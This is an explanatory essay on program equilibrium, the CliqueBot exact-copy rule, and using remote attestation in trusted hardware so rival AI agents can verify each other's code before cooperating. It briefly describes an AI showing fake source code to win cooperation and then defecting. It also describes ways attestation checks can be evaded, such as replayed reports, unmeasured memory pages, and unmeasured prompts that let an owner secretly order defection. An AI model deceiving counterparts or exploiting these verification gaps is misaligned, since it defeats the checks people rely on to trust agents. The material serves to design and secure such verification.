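# Cooperation by matching attested code: exact-copy rules, approved lists of measurements, and how they are updated and agreed

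## Program games and remote attestation: the background

Software agents that trade for different owners face an old problem in trade: an exchange can benefit both sides even though neither has a reason to keep its half of the bargain. Suppose that two agents, A and B, each hold a dataset that the other's owner wants. Giving a dataset away lowers the holder's payoff by 1, and receiving one raises the recipient's payoff by 3. The agents meet once and send their files at the same moment, and no court or platform steps in if one of them sends an empty file. Either agent can freely promise to deliver and then break the promise without penalty.

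Game theorists call this situation the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating means sending the real dataset, and defecting means keeping it. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both agents cooperate, each gets R = 2 (a gain of 3 minus the cost of 1). If both defect, each gets P = 0. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 3 and the cooperator gets S = −1. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma.

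If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting gives A exactly 1 more whatever B does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. B's position is the same, so both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent could go from 2 to 3 by defecting.

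Both agents already know everything about the game, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out, so more communication would not help. They lack a way to bind themselves. If A could commit to cooperating if and only if B cooperates, B would get 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it would cooperate. Human buyers and sellers solve the same problem with government-backed currency, credit cards and consumer protection law, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists trusted hardware among the newer devices that could solve it for software. The commitment must also be credible, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines as other actors believing that the committed party will follow through.

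But the two agents can't follow the rule "I cooperate if you do", because they act simultaneously and neither can respond to what the other has not yet done.

### Programs as strategies

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, got round this by having the players submit programs instead of actions. He took the idea from John von Neumann's account of the computer, in which a program is both instructions to execute and a file that other programs can read. In his example, two programmers decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Each gives a program to a shared computer. The programs can read each other's text, and each then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Both texts exist before either program runs, so each program can respond to the other's text without waiting for its action.

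In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and outputs an action. If the two programs are p₁ and p₂, player 1's action is p₁(p₂), the output of p₁ when its input is p₂, and player 2's action is p₂(p₁). Player i receives uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)), where uᵢ is the payoff from the table. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) write the outcome as one line of Python that feeds each agent's source code to the other. Two of their simplest agents ignore their input, with one always cooperating and the other always defecting. A match between them gives the cooperator −1 and the defector 3.

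Every program has to stop and produce an action, since a program that ran forever would leave its owner's move undefined. Tennenholtz guarantees this with a small language that has no loops, while *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also allows a program that never stops to be treated as a defector. A program may also need its own text, for instance to compare it with the other program's. The modeller can supply that text, or the programmer can write a program that reproduces its own source code, a known technique that the same 2022 paper traces in this setting to a 1984 paper by McAfee.

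A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs, meaning a pair of programs from which neither player gains by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium, because nobody can earn more than 0 against a program that always defects. But there are now other equilibria too. The argument for defection compared A's two payoffs while holding B's action fixed. In a program game, B's action may change when A's owner submits a different program, because B's program reads the text of A's. Two copies of a program that cooperates only with identical copies of itself therefore cooperate in equilibrium, since changing either one would make the other defect.

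All of this rests on two assumptions, that each side sees the program the other actually runs and that this program determines the other's action. Tennenholtz gets the first from the shared computer, which runs the same files that the players submitted and compared, and he assumes that the players' actions follow from the output. Critch and colleagues stipulate that every agent carries a valid copy of its own source code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls full transparency "a strong descriptive assumption". It is strong because a deployed AI model typically answers queries without exposing its weights, and two agents may know little more about each other than which company or model family they come from. Agents A and B run on separate machines under separate owners, so neither assumption holds automatically.

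### Hashes, protected hardware and remote attestation

To check whether two programs are identical, engineers usually start with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest (64 hexadecimal characters) whether the file is a one-line script or a model of many gigabytes. The same file always gives the same digest. Changing a single character gives a digest that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same digest. Two parties can therefore check whether they hold the same program by comparing 64 characters.

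The digest of a binary identifies it but guarantees nothing about its behaviour, a point that Sadeghi and Stüble made in 2004 and Imamura (2026) repeats in *Attestable Audit*. Someone who has only the digest knows that a program with that digest is running, but has to take its behaviour on trust.

A digest also proves little when the machine's owner reports it, because the owner can report any digest. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the owner no longer does the reporting. A TEE is an area isolated by the processor, where a program runs without its host being able to read or alter it, as long as the hardware's protections are not broken. Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and ARM's TrustZone are implementations. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks and cryptographic keys, and that cloud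 companies sell them as "confidential computing". *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) divides the protection into four properties: a launch that others can verify, memory that the host's operating system cannot reach, protected channels for input and output, and encrypted storage. An agent checking what it is dealing with depends mostly on the first two.

The proviso about the hardware matters more here than in many other uses. Threat models for TEEs often exclude physical tampering, as the one in *zk-Agreements* (2025) does. But in a prisoner's dilemma, the counterpart's owner, who gains 1 by cheating, may have physical access to the machine. If a cloud company hosts the agent, the company has that access instead of the owner.

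Remote attestation is the procedure by which a TEE tells a distant party what it has loaded. When B wants to check A, it runs roughly like this:

1. B sends A a challenge, a fresh random number known as a nonce. An old recording of an honest answer cannot contain it.
2. The hardware under A supplies the measurement, a hash of the program that it took when it loaded that program. (Real measurements can cover other things too.)
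3. The hardware puts the measurement and the nonce into a report and signs the report with a key bound to the chip. A's owner has no access to that key.
4. B, or a service that B trusts, checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with its reference values, the measurements it has decided to accept.

The nonce shows only that the hardware signed the report after B issued the challenge. The hardware may have taken the measurement itself weeks earlier, at start-up.

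The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has published a common vocabulary for these exchanges. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), better known as RFC 9334, defines a set of roles and the messages that pass between them, but does not specify the exact protocol. Five of the roles matter when B checks A.

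| Role | Task | Who holds it when B checks A |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, a set of claims about its own state | A's program and the TEE around it |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | B, or a service that B trusts |
| Relying party | Uses the result to decide what to do | B, which has to cooperate or defect |
| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware measures and signs properly | The chip's manufacturer |
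| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to compare against | Usually the program's author |

One party can hold several roles. If B runs its own verifier, it is both verifier and relying party, and when A checks B in return, they swap roles. One side has to attest first, and Birkholz and colleagues observe that its evidence typically has to be safe to show to a party that has not yet proved anything. They also describe two models for when the verifier is a separate service. In the "passport" model, A gets a result from the verifier and presents it to B. In the "background-check" model, A gives its evidence to B, which passes it on to the verifier.

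With these roles, B relies on the manufacturer and on whoever supplied the reference values, rather than on the word of A's owner. The verifier has to store the manufacturer's key before it can check any endorsement. If the program is open source, B may not need to trust the supplier of the reference values, because it can build the program from source and compute the expected measurement itself. Imamura adds that the build has to be reproducible, so that the same source always yields the same binary. If only the binary is public, B can measure that, but if the source and binary are both secret, B has to believe the program's author.

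Researchers have started to build attestation into systems of AI agents. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, in which each agent's messages carry a cryptographic commitment to its full software configuration, so other agents can check that configuration before letting the agent into a shared task. CrossGuard, which *AI Identity* (2026) covers, lets agents on Intel's TDX and agents on AMD's SEV-SNP attest to each other. Both designs aim to secure interactions between agents that want to work together, and neither is a test of whether attestation gets rivals to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

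### Showing a program and running it

If A only sends B what it says is its source code, B can't tell whether that code controls A's actions. Nisan Stiennon gives an example in an exchange printed in *Proof of Collusion*, an online essay about cooperation between AIs that can verify each other. An AI writes a program that cooperates if and only if its counterpart does, presents it as "my source code", receives cooperation and then defects, because a different program decides what it does. Stiennon writes the missing condition as an equation: A1, the agent that acts, must be the same as A2, the agent on display. No proof about A2 alone, however rigorous, establishes that they are the same.

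Suppose each owner can show one program and run another. B's running program can respond only to the program A shows. So whatever A shows and whatever B does, A earns 1 more by running a program that defects than by running one that cooperates. The same is true for B. Both owners therefore run programs that defect, whatever they show, and each gets 0, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Attestation is meant to ensure that the program A shows is the one it runs. B builds the source code that A has shown, computes the measurement it should have, and compares that with the measurement in the signed report. If A's owner has loaded something else, the measurements differ, and the owner cannot sign a false report without the chip's key. Stiennon names secure enclaves (a kind of TEE), secure boot (which checks software as a machine starts), and audits of chip factories as parts of a remedy.

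This satisfies the first assumption of the program game. The second needs more, because the report covers only the program inside the TEE, and A's owner can still run any other program outside it. An honest agent could run inside the TEE, attest correctly and agree to cooperate while a second program sends B the empty file. B therefore needs the action itself to come from the attested program, for example as a message signed with a key that only that program holds.

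## Cooperating only with exact copies of oneself

Suppose now that both assumptions hold. A and B each see the program the other really runs, and that program decides whether the dataset goes out. The simplest program that gets them to cooperate compares two texts:

```
CliqueBot(other_text):
    if other_text == my_text:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

CliqueBot only checks whether the other program's file is the same as its own, character for character. It never runs the other program or tries to predict what it will do. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues chose the name in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) because the program cooperates only with the "clique" of agents identical to itself.

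### Why neither side gains by switching

If both owners submit CliqueBot, each copy finds its own text on the other side. Both cooperate, and each owner gets 2.

If A's owner submits a different program, Z, B's copy of CliqueBot reads Z, finds a difference and defects. A then gets 0 if Z defects and −1 if Z cooperates, or −x on average if Z cooperates with probability x. So A earns at most 0 by switching, compared with 2 by staying with CliqueBot. The same is true for B's owner, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

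The proof doesn't depend on how Z works. Even if Z were far more capable than CliqueBot, CliqueBot would still defect against it because Z's text is different. Tennenholtz proves the result for any prisoner's dilemma, and his proof doesn't use T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, because a program that differs from CliqueBot never meets a cooperating CliqueBot. T could be 300 instead of 3 and A's owner would still lose 2 by switching. In a repeated game, by contrast, a large enough one-off gain can make it worth ending a profitable relationship.

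The equilibrium proof concerns what the counterpart can gain, but A's owner may care more about what CliqueBot can lose. Barasz and colleagues call an agent X *unexploitable* if there is no agent Y such that X cooperates with Y while Y defects against X. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only when Y's text is identical to its own, in which case Y is also a CliqueBot facing a CliqueBot and cooperates too. CliqueBot's owner therefore never gets −1, whoever wrote the other program. The worst result is 0, the same as for a program that always defects.

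Always defecting is also unexploitable, but it rules out mutual cooperation. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) compares CliqueBot, which he called MIRROR, with a program that always defects. In his imaginary tournament, each player reads its opponent's program and plays it once. In his version, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. He entered five copies of each program. Each MIRROR meets four copies of itself and five defectors, so it scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13 points. Each defector scores 9 × 1 = 9. A lone MIRROR among nine defectors would tie with them at 9, while two MIRRORs among eight defectors would each beat them 10 to 9.

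Howard also considered the opposite case, where a few newcomers enter a population of MIRRORs. Nearly every program the newcomers meet defects against them, while the MIRRORs keep earning 2 from each other, so if successful programs multiply, the newcomers die out. He saw this as the one-shot counterpart of a famous result about tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat had done very well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated game.

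### How a program can contain its own text

The pseudocode takes `my_text` as given. Tennenholtz's version doesn't need it, because it tests whether program 1 equals program 2. A program that receives only its counterpart's text has to reproduce its own. It can't do that by containing a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on.

The solution is to store the instructions once as data and use that data twice. Write s for a string of instructions, and "s" for the same string inside quotation marks. The whole program is s followed by "s". The instructions tell the machine to take the string between the quotation marks and check two things about the counterpart's text:

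1. It begins with that string.
2. The rest of it is that string again, in quotation marks.

A text that passes both checks is s followed by "s", which is exactly the program doing the checking.

Howard wrote this first as a paragraph of English and then as a 37-line BASIC program. The first 18 lines make the comparison, the next 18 repeat them as data, and the last line is END. The program goes through its stored data twice. On the first pass, it compares the data with the counterpart's first 18 lines. On the second, it puts the word DATA in front of each stored line and compares the result with the counterpart's data lines. It prints "Different Program" at the first mismatch and "Same Program" if it finds none.

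Programmers call this technique quining. The recursion theorem, proved by the logician Stephen Kleene, shows that the method is general. For any program F that takes two inputs, there is a program e such that e(y) gives the same result as F(e, y) for every input y, so e behaves like F with e's own text as the first input. To get CliqueBot, let F(x, y) cooperate if x = y and defect otherwise. The theorem then gives a program e that cooperates if its input is e and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues, whose agents are formulas of arithmetic, use the corresponding tool from logic, the diagonal lemma.

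### Four discoveries of the same rule

The rule grew out of an argument about people. In 1966 Anatol Rapoport suggested that a rational player in the prisoner's dilemma could expect an equally rational opponent in the same position to reach the same decision. The only possible results would then be mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so each should cooperate. Howard found this argument unusual and wanted to avoid debating free will or backward causation to settle it. He replaced the people with programs, so that comparing two files could show whether both players reason the same way.

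He credits the economist Ken Binmore with the idea of studying players who have their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode a program's complete text) written on their foreheads. Barasz and colleagues point out that Binmore himself thought it irrational to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. An earlier program, entered by J. Graaskamp in Axelrod's tournaments, tried to recognise its twin by the way it played the first 56 moves. A one-shot game has no earlier moves, so a program has to recognise its twin from its text.

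Just before his paper went to print, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had already established the result in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, and he added a note saying so. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, the rule appeared again in section 10.4 of Ariel Rubinstein's book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998). Tennenholtz's 2004 paper, which introduced the term "program equilibrium", also contains the rule but cites none of the three earlier texts.

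### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Comparing texts can enforce other agreements besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz's second theorem describes all the agreements that can be enforced this way, and it uses two definitions.

A player's *minimax value* is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it down to when it replies as well as it can. For A this is

v_A = min over B's strategies of (max over A's actions of A's expected payoff),

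where B's strategies include random mixtures of cooperating and defecting. If B defects, the best A can do is defect too and get 0. If B cooperates with any positive probability, A can get more than 0. So v_A = 0, and v_B is also 0.

A pair of payoffs is *feasible* if the players can reach it on average with strategies that randomize independently. Suppose A cooperates with probability x and B with probability y. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so A gets 3y − x on average and B gets 3x − y. The feasible pairs are therefore (3y − x, 3x − y) for all x and y between 0 and 1.

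The theorem, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), is that a program equilibrium can achieve a set of payoffs if and only if they are feasible and give each player at least its minimax value. Game theorists have similar "folk theorems" for repeated games, in which players keep to a bargain because the others would punish a breach in later rounds. A program game doesn't need later rounds because each program detects that the other's text is different before anyone acts, and can punish immediately.

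To prove that the payoffs are achievable, choose a pair of strategies that produces them and write both strategies into a single text. Both owners submit that text, which works like this:

1. Compare the other program's text with my own. If they differ, play the strategy that holds its owner to the minimax value.
2. If they match, look up my index (1 or 2) and play the part of the bargain written for that index.

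When the texts match, the players carry out the chosen bargain. An owner who submits a different text gets at most the minimax value, which is no more than the bargain gives, so no owner gains by switching.

Conversely, no equilibrium with two players gives an owner less than the minimax value, because each owner can submit a program that ignores the other's text and plays the strategy that guarantees that value. In the prisoner's dilemma, this program always defects and never gets less than 0, so an owner who was getting less would switch to it.

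The index in step 2 allows unequal bargains. Without it, two copies of the same text would have to use the same probability, x = y, and each would get 2x. With it, one text can have player 1 deliver half the time and player 2 always deliver. Then x = ½ and y = 1, so A gets 3 − ½ = 2.5 and B gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. B would get at most 0 if its owner submitted a different program, so the owner has no reason to switch. If A delivers only a third of the time, A gets about 2.67 and B gets exactly 0, and the pair is still an equilibrium. The theorem does not determine which bargain is chosen, so the owners have to agree on one before they can submit matching programs.

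When A's strategy is random, the program's text fixes only the probability that A delivers the file, and A's owner would like every draw to come out as "keep the file". In Tennenholtz's model, the shared computer makes the draw. On separate machines, A's program would need random numbers that A's owner can't choose.

Requiring players to draw separately also limits which bargains are feasible in some games. It rules out none in the dataset exchange, because separate draws can already produce any average of the four cells in the payoff table. But two people who want to meet and prefer different places might like to toss one coin to decide where to go. If each tosses a separate coin, they miss each other half the time. Tennenholtz leaves such mixtures of programs for further study, while Cooper and colleagues analyse a version of the program game in which all programs read the same random numbers.

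With three or more players, comparing texts also has the advantage of identifying who deviated. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which players 2 and 3 each choose between giving 3 points to every player, including themselves, and taking 8 only for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing or move 3 points from one of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 give and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. Suppose player 2 submits a different program and takes the 8. Under Tennenholtz's construction, player 1 then moves 3 points from player 2 to player 3, and player 3 stops giving, so player 2 ends up with 5 instead of 6. If player 1 punished player 3 by mistake, player 2 would end up with 11. Comparing texts rules out this mistake. When programs simulate each other, it can be hard to identify who defected first, and Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers such programs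 cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

### What a match proves

A match establishes that A and B run the same function f. If f is deterministic and sees only the other program's text, both programs take the action f(f), but the match doesn't establish that this action is "cooperate".

Two matching programs cooperate only if their code has them cooperate when they match. Two copies of a program that always defects match perfectly, and each owner gets 0. Two copies of a trading agent also match perfectly if their code keeps the dataset whenever no court can make the agent deliver it. CliqueBot cooperates with its copy because its third line is an instruction to do so. If that line were "Defect", the copies would still match, but neither would cooperate. The proof that CliqueBot is unexploitable therefore relied on that line as well as on the match.

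Rapoport's argument has the same gap when applied to people. Douglas Hofstadter, who defended a version of it under the name "superrationality", ran a one-shot tournament among human players. Howard reports that most of them seem to have accepted the standard argument for defecting, and defected. They may well have reasoned alike, but this didn't lead them to cooperate.

Owners can check the missing claim before they commit by reading the code or running two copies against each other. A trial run is conclusive only if the real game gives the programs the same inputs. Howard defined a program to include any stored data it uses, so two copies with different memories of past games are different types and do not match. Tennenholtz's index is also an input that can differ between copies, which is why two identical texts can give A 2.5 and B 0.5.

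A match isn't necessary for cooperation either. Howard describes two programs with different texts, P and Q, each of which recognises the other and cooperates with it. Neither recognises a copy of itself, so two copies of P defect against each other.

He also considers the objection that two players with the same program are really one individual, which would leave no dilemma to solve. He answers with a program that compares only the subroutines the two sides use to play the prisoner's dilemma, so two such programs could cooperate even if they differed in everything else they do. The owners' interests also stay separate. Close relatives share genes, so their payoffs in effect add together and the dilemma disappears, but A's owner gets nothing from B's gains, however similar their software is.

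### One added space

Howard had already noticed the rule's main weakness in 1988. If someone adds a few spaces to one line of his BASIC program and changes the stored copy of that line to match, the new program still recognises itself and follows exactly the same rule, but it and the original defect against each other.

Later authors make the same objection with other examples. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls the program IsMeBot and shows that if one copy has a single added comment, the two versions defect against each other. They would also defect if one owner wrote in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues note that two agents defect even if they differ only in how they encode formulas as numbers, and compare a world of such agents to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Caspar Oesterheld, in *A Note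 on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, considers programs that achieve cooperation by other means, such as proving that the other side will cooperate. He shows that four of these can cooperate with one another, but CliqueBot defects against all four and they defect against it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for defecting against programs that do exactly what it does.

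The losses grow quickly as the number of versions increases. Suppose that ten agents each meet the other nine once, with the payoffs of the dataset exchange. If all ten run the same file, each gets 9 × 2 = 18. If five of them run a version with an extra space, each agent meets only four copies of itself and gets 4 × 2 = 8. If every owner has a slightly different version, all ten get 0, the same as if they had always defected, even though every version may be a correct CliqueBot.

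The objection is compatible with the equilibrium proof, which assumes that two owners have already submitted the same text and shows only that neither would switch. The objection is nearly fatal for owners who write their programs independently, because they will almost never produce identical files. It is less serious for owners who can easily download exact copies of one published file, though they still need to agree on which file to use.

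A mismatch also does limited damage, because CliqueBot misses a chance to earn 2 but never ends up with −1. The strictness that makes it miss deals also protects it. Howard explains this with the "green-beard effect" from evolutionary biology. Suppose a gene gives its carriers a green beard and makes them generous to anyone else who has one. A mutant with the beard but not the generosity can exploit the others. CliqueBot is safe from such mutants because it checks the other program's entire text, and a program that behaves differently must have different text.

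A looser comparison has to keep this protection. A program could delete comments and extra spaces from both texts before comparing them, which would be safe as long as the deleted parts had no effect on what either program does. But no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. Barasz and colleagues mention a simpler way to accept more programs, which is to give the program a list of acceptable texts. Whoever writes the list must include only programs that would cooperate in return. Barasz and colleagues still consider this approach brittle, because the program can't evaluate one that isn't on the list.

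## Applying the exact-copy rule to attested measurements

When A and B run on separate machines, CliqueBot can compare attested measurements instead of texts:

```
CliqueBot(attestation):
    mine = the hardware's measurement of this program
    theirs = the measurement in attestation
    if attestation is valid and theirs == mine:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

Suppose that both owners have loaded the same file into a TEE. The two copies then go through five steps.

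1. A's program asks its hardware for its own measurement, m_A. B's program does the same and gets m_B.
2. Each program creates a new key pair for the session and sends the other its public key and a fresh nonce. The private keys stay inside the TEEs.
3. Each program hashes its own public key, the other's public key and the two nonces, in that order. It asks its hardware for an attestation that contains this hash as well as the measurement.
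4. Each program checks the manufacturer's signature on the other's attestation and checks that the hash fits the current session. Then it compares the other's measurement with its own.
5. If m_A = m_B, each program encrypts its dataset for the other's session key and sends it. If not, it keeps the dataset.

Step 3 works because the hardware lets a program put data it chooses into the report. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) allows 512 bits, enough for a hash. Without the session key in the report, A's owner could take a valid attestation from a genuine CliqueBot and present it as a different program's. zkSecurity (2025), which audited a system called dstack, describes the same risk for web connections. Dstack runs ordinary server applications in virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX and puts each application's public key into the report, so nobody can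 reuse the report with another key.

The order of the keys also matters, because CliqueBot expects its counterpart's attestation to contain the same measurement as its own. If both sides hashed the keys in the same order, A's owner could send B's attestation back to B, and it would pass every check.

Attestation adds little delay. *Proof-of-Guardrail*, which tested AI agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, measured about 98 milliseconds to generate an attestation and 5 to check one. Running the agent inside the enclave slowed its responses more, by 25% to 38%.

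But the protocol can't guarantee delivery. A's owner controls the network connection and could let B's dataset in while blocking A's from going out. Each program could hold the dataset it receives inside its TEE until both confirm receipt, but A's owner could then block the last confirmation. The shared computer in Tennenholtz's model avoids this problem because it carries out both actions itself. Owners with separate machines need a substitute, such as an escrow service that releases both files together.

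### Own measurement in place of a quine

The version of CliqueBot that compares texts has to reproduce its own text by quining. Comparing hashes instead doesn't remove the difficulty, because writing a program's hash into its own file would change the file, and so its hash.

The hardware removes the difficulty by measuring the program from outside. It hashes the completed file before CliqueBot requests its measurement, so the source code needs only an instruction to request the measurement and another to compare it.

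An SGX program gets its measurement in a report from the processor. On TDX, software inside the virtual machine requests a report from a module that Intel supplies, and version 6.16 of the Linux kernel (2025) also lets a program read its own measurements as files. On AMD's hardware, the request passes through the host's software, but it is encrypted, so the host can't change the answer.

A's owner gains nothing by running CliqueBot outside a TEE and feeding it a false measurement, because the program then has no valid attestation to show B. But a cloud company that hosts A's agent could run CliqueBot on an unprotected machine and trick it into matching a program that defects. A's owner can prevent this by checking the agent's attestation remotely before giving it the dataset.

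The equilibrium proof still works with these substitutions, as long as any program that behaves differently has a different measurement and nobody can forge a report.

### What the measurement contains

Manufacturers measure different things.

| Hardware | Measurement | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | MRENCLAVE | The code and data of one application at launch | Files and settings that the application loads later |
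| Intel TDX | MRTD | The initial memory of a virtual machine, typically its start-up firmware | The operating system and applications, which software can record in four runtime registers |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Launch digest | The initial memory of a virtual machine and the starting state of its processors | Pages that the host marks as unmeasured, and software that loads later |

SGX builds MRENCLAVE, a SHA-256 hash, while it loads the application. For each memory page, it adds information about the page, including its permissions, to the hash and then adds the page's contents. The hash is final once loading finishes. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) points out that an SGX report shows the program as it was at that moment, and that a remote verifier can't see later changes.

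On TDX, a match on MRTD alone would prove very little. Intel (2025) explains that the initial memory typically holds the virtual machine's BIOS and that most of the other code and data arrives later. Two machines with the same MRTD could therefore go on to load completely different agents. The four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, fill this gap. Software can only extend a register, replacing its value with a hash of the old value and the new data:

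RTMR_new = hash(RTMR_old, new data).

A program that loads later can't restore an earlier value, so it can't erase the record of what loaded before it. In dstack, RTMR0 covers firmware, RTMR1 covers the kernel (the core of the operating system), and RTMR2 covers the kernel's start-up options, which include a hash of the main file system. RTMR3 records the application. Each layer has to measure the next one correctly before starting it, so a match on the application is reliable evidence only if the earlier layers match too. A and B therefore have to compare all five values.

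AMD's firmware builds its launch digest one page at a time:

D_new = SHA-384(D_old, hash of contents, page type, address, permissions).

The formula omits a few fields of the real input. It includes each page's type because the host can mark a page as unmeasured, in which case the firmware enters zero in place of the hash of the page's contents. The digest then still depends on the page's existence and location, but not on its contents. If an agent read its instructions from such a page, the agent's owner could change them without changing the digest.

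Some important settings are in the attestation report but outside the digest. AMD's report includes a policy that records whether the host may debug the virtual machine. If debugging is allowed, the host can have the firmware decrypt the machine's memory, so CliqueBot should refuse to cooperate even when the digests match. AMD's and Intel's reports also have fields for configuration data that the hardware doesn't interpret. If Intel's field is set, dstack refuses to start unless the value equals the hash of the application's configuration file.

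### False mismatches and reproducible builds

In a false mismatch, two programs behave the same but have different measurements. CliqueBot then defects, and each owner gets 0 instead of 2.

The same source code can easily produce different files. A different compiler version usually changes the output, and even the same compiler may produce a different file on a second run. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) lists several reasons. Compilers insert the time of the build, linkers record where files were stored, and builds that run tasks in parallel may order their results differently. These differences need not affect what the program does, but CliqueBot will not cooperate with a version whose file differs from its own.

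A reproducible build removes these differences if the source, dependencies, tools, instructions and environment are the same. Developers have to remove timestamps, put files in a fixed order and control every other source of variation. If one component varies, the final hash changes. The build system Nix keeps the source and tools the same, but the output can still vary if a tool isn't deterministic.

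Two owners can get matching measurements without a reproducible build by downloading the same ready-made file, but they then have to trust the publisher about what the file does. With a reproducible build, each owner can check the file against its source. Dstack includes a tool that calculates the expected register values on a machine without TDX, so an owner can calculate them before renting TDX hardware.

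Arko and Asad's system, Kettle, connects a file to its source in another way. It runs the build inside a TEE, which signs a record of the source, the tools and the resulting file. An owner can check the signature instead of repeating the build. That helps the owners decide which file to trust, but two separate Kettle builds of the same source could still produce different files, and CliqueBot would reject the match if they did. To match, both owners would have to run the output of the same build.

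Even if A and B build identical files, their measurements can differ, because measurements also cover the environment around the program. For example, they differ if A's virtual machine has newer firmware than B's. On AMD's hardware, the digest includes the starting state that the host loads for each virtual processor, so a machine with four processors may not match one with eight. A program on Intel's hardware can't match a copy on AMD's, because the two companies hash different data in different ways. Agents would need a list of accepted measurements to recognize copies across both kinds of hardware.

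By default, Dstack gives each installation an instance ID based on a random seed and records it in RTMR3, so two otherwise identical copies of an application have different RTMR3 values. The owners can turn the ID off in the application's configuration. Alternatively, CliqueBot could read the log of what went into RTMR3, check that the log produces the reported value, and ignore the entry for the ID. Ignoring the ID is safe only if the application never uses it to decide what to do.

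### False matches

A false match occurs when two programs have the same measurement but behave differently. This error is worse for CliqueBot's owner, who can lose 1 instead of missing a gain of 2.

The dataset exchange allows a false match, because A's owner supplies the dataset after the program starts and could supply an empty file. The program would still match, cooperate and send that file. Including each dataset in the measurement wouldn't help, because A and B hold different datasets and would never match. Instead, the program could check its file against a hash that both owners agreed on beforehand, or run a quality test that is part of the measured code.

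Gregor and colleagues argue that a measurement has to be complete, covering everything that could determine the program's behaviour, and fresh, reflecting how the program behaves now. Real systems often leave out settings that an owner may want to keep private or change later. In dstack, the measured configuration lists the environment variables that the application may use, which are named settings a program reads when it starts. But the events that zkSecurity lists for RTMR3 don't include the variables' values or the optional user configuration file. If an owner put an agent's system prompt in one of those places, two agents with different prompts could have identical registers.

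The system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* measures a public wrapper that contains a safety filter, then loads the developer's private agent into the wrapper. The measurement deliberately excludes the agent, so a user can verify that the filter ran without seeing the agent. If CliqueBot relied on these measurements, a match between two wrappers would not show whether the agents inside them cooperate.

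A language-model agent has at least five parts that could affect its choice.

| Part | How it can change the choice | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning can make the model defect | A hash of the complete weights file |
| System prompt | One added sentence can tell the model to keep the dataset | The full text |
| Tools | A tool can return false information or send files itself | The tools' code and settings, plus the identity of any outside service |
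| Sampling settings | They change how often the model picks each answer | All settings, and the code that supplies random numbers |
| Owner's instructions | The owner can order the model to defect | The full text, or code that keeps them away from the choice |

If the model itself decides whether to cooperate, all five need to be measured. The measured program can contain the weights' hash and refuse to load weights that don't match it, so the weights don't have to be in memory at launch. This check doesn't work if the model runs on someone else's servers, as it did in the *Proof-of-Guardrail* experiments. The measured code can confirm that it has reached the real provider, but the provider could change the model at any time.

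Even a complete match doesn't make a model's choice certain when sampling is random. If each copy independently cooperates 95% of the time, each owner gets 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 on average.

The owners' instructions are the hardest part to handle. A and B work for different people, whose instructions will normally differ, so including the instructions in the measurement would almost always produce a mismatch. Leaving them out lets either owner secretly order a defection.

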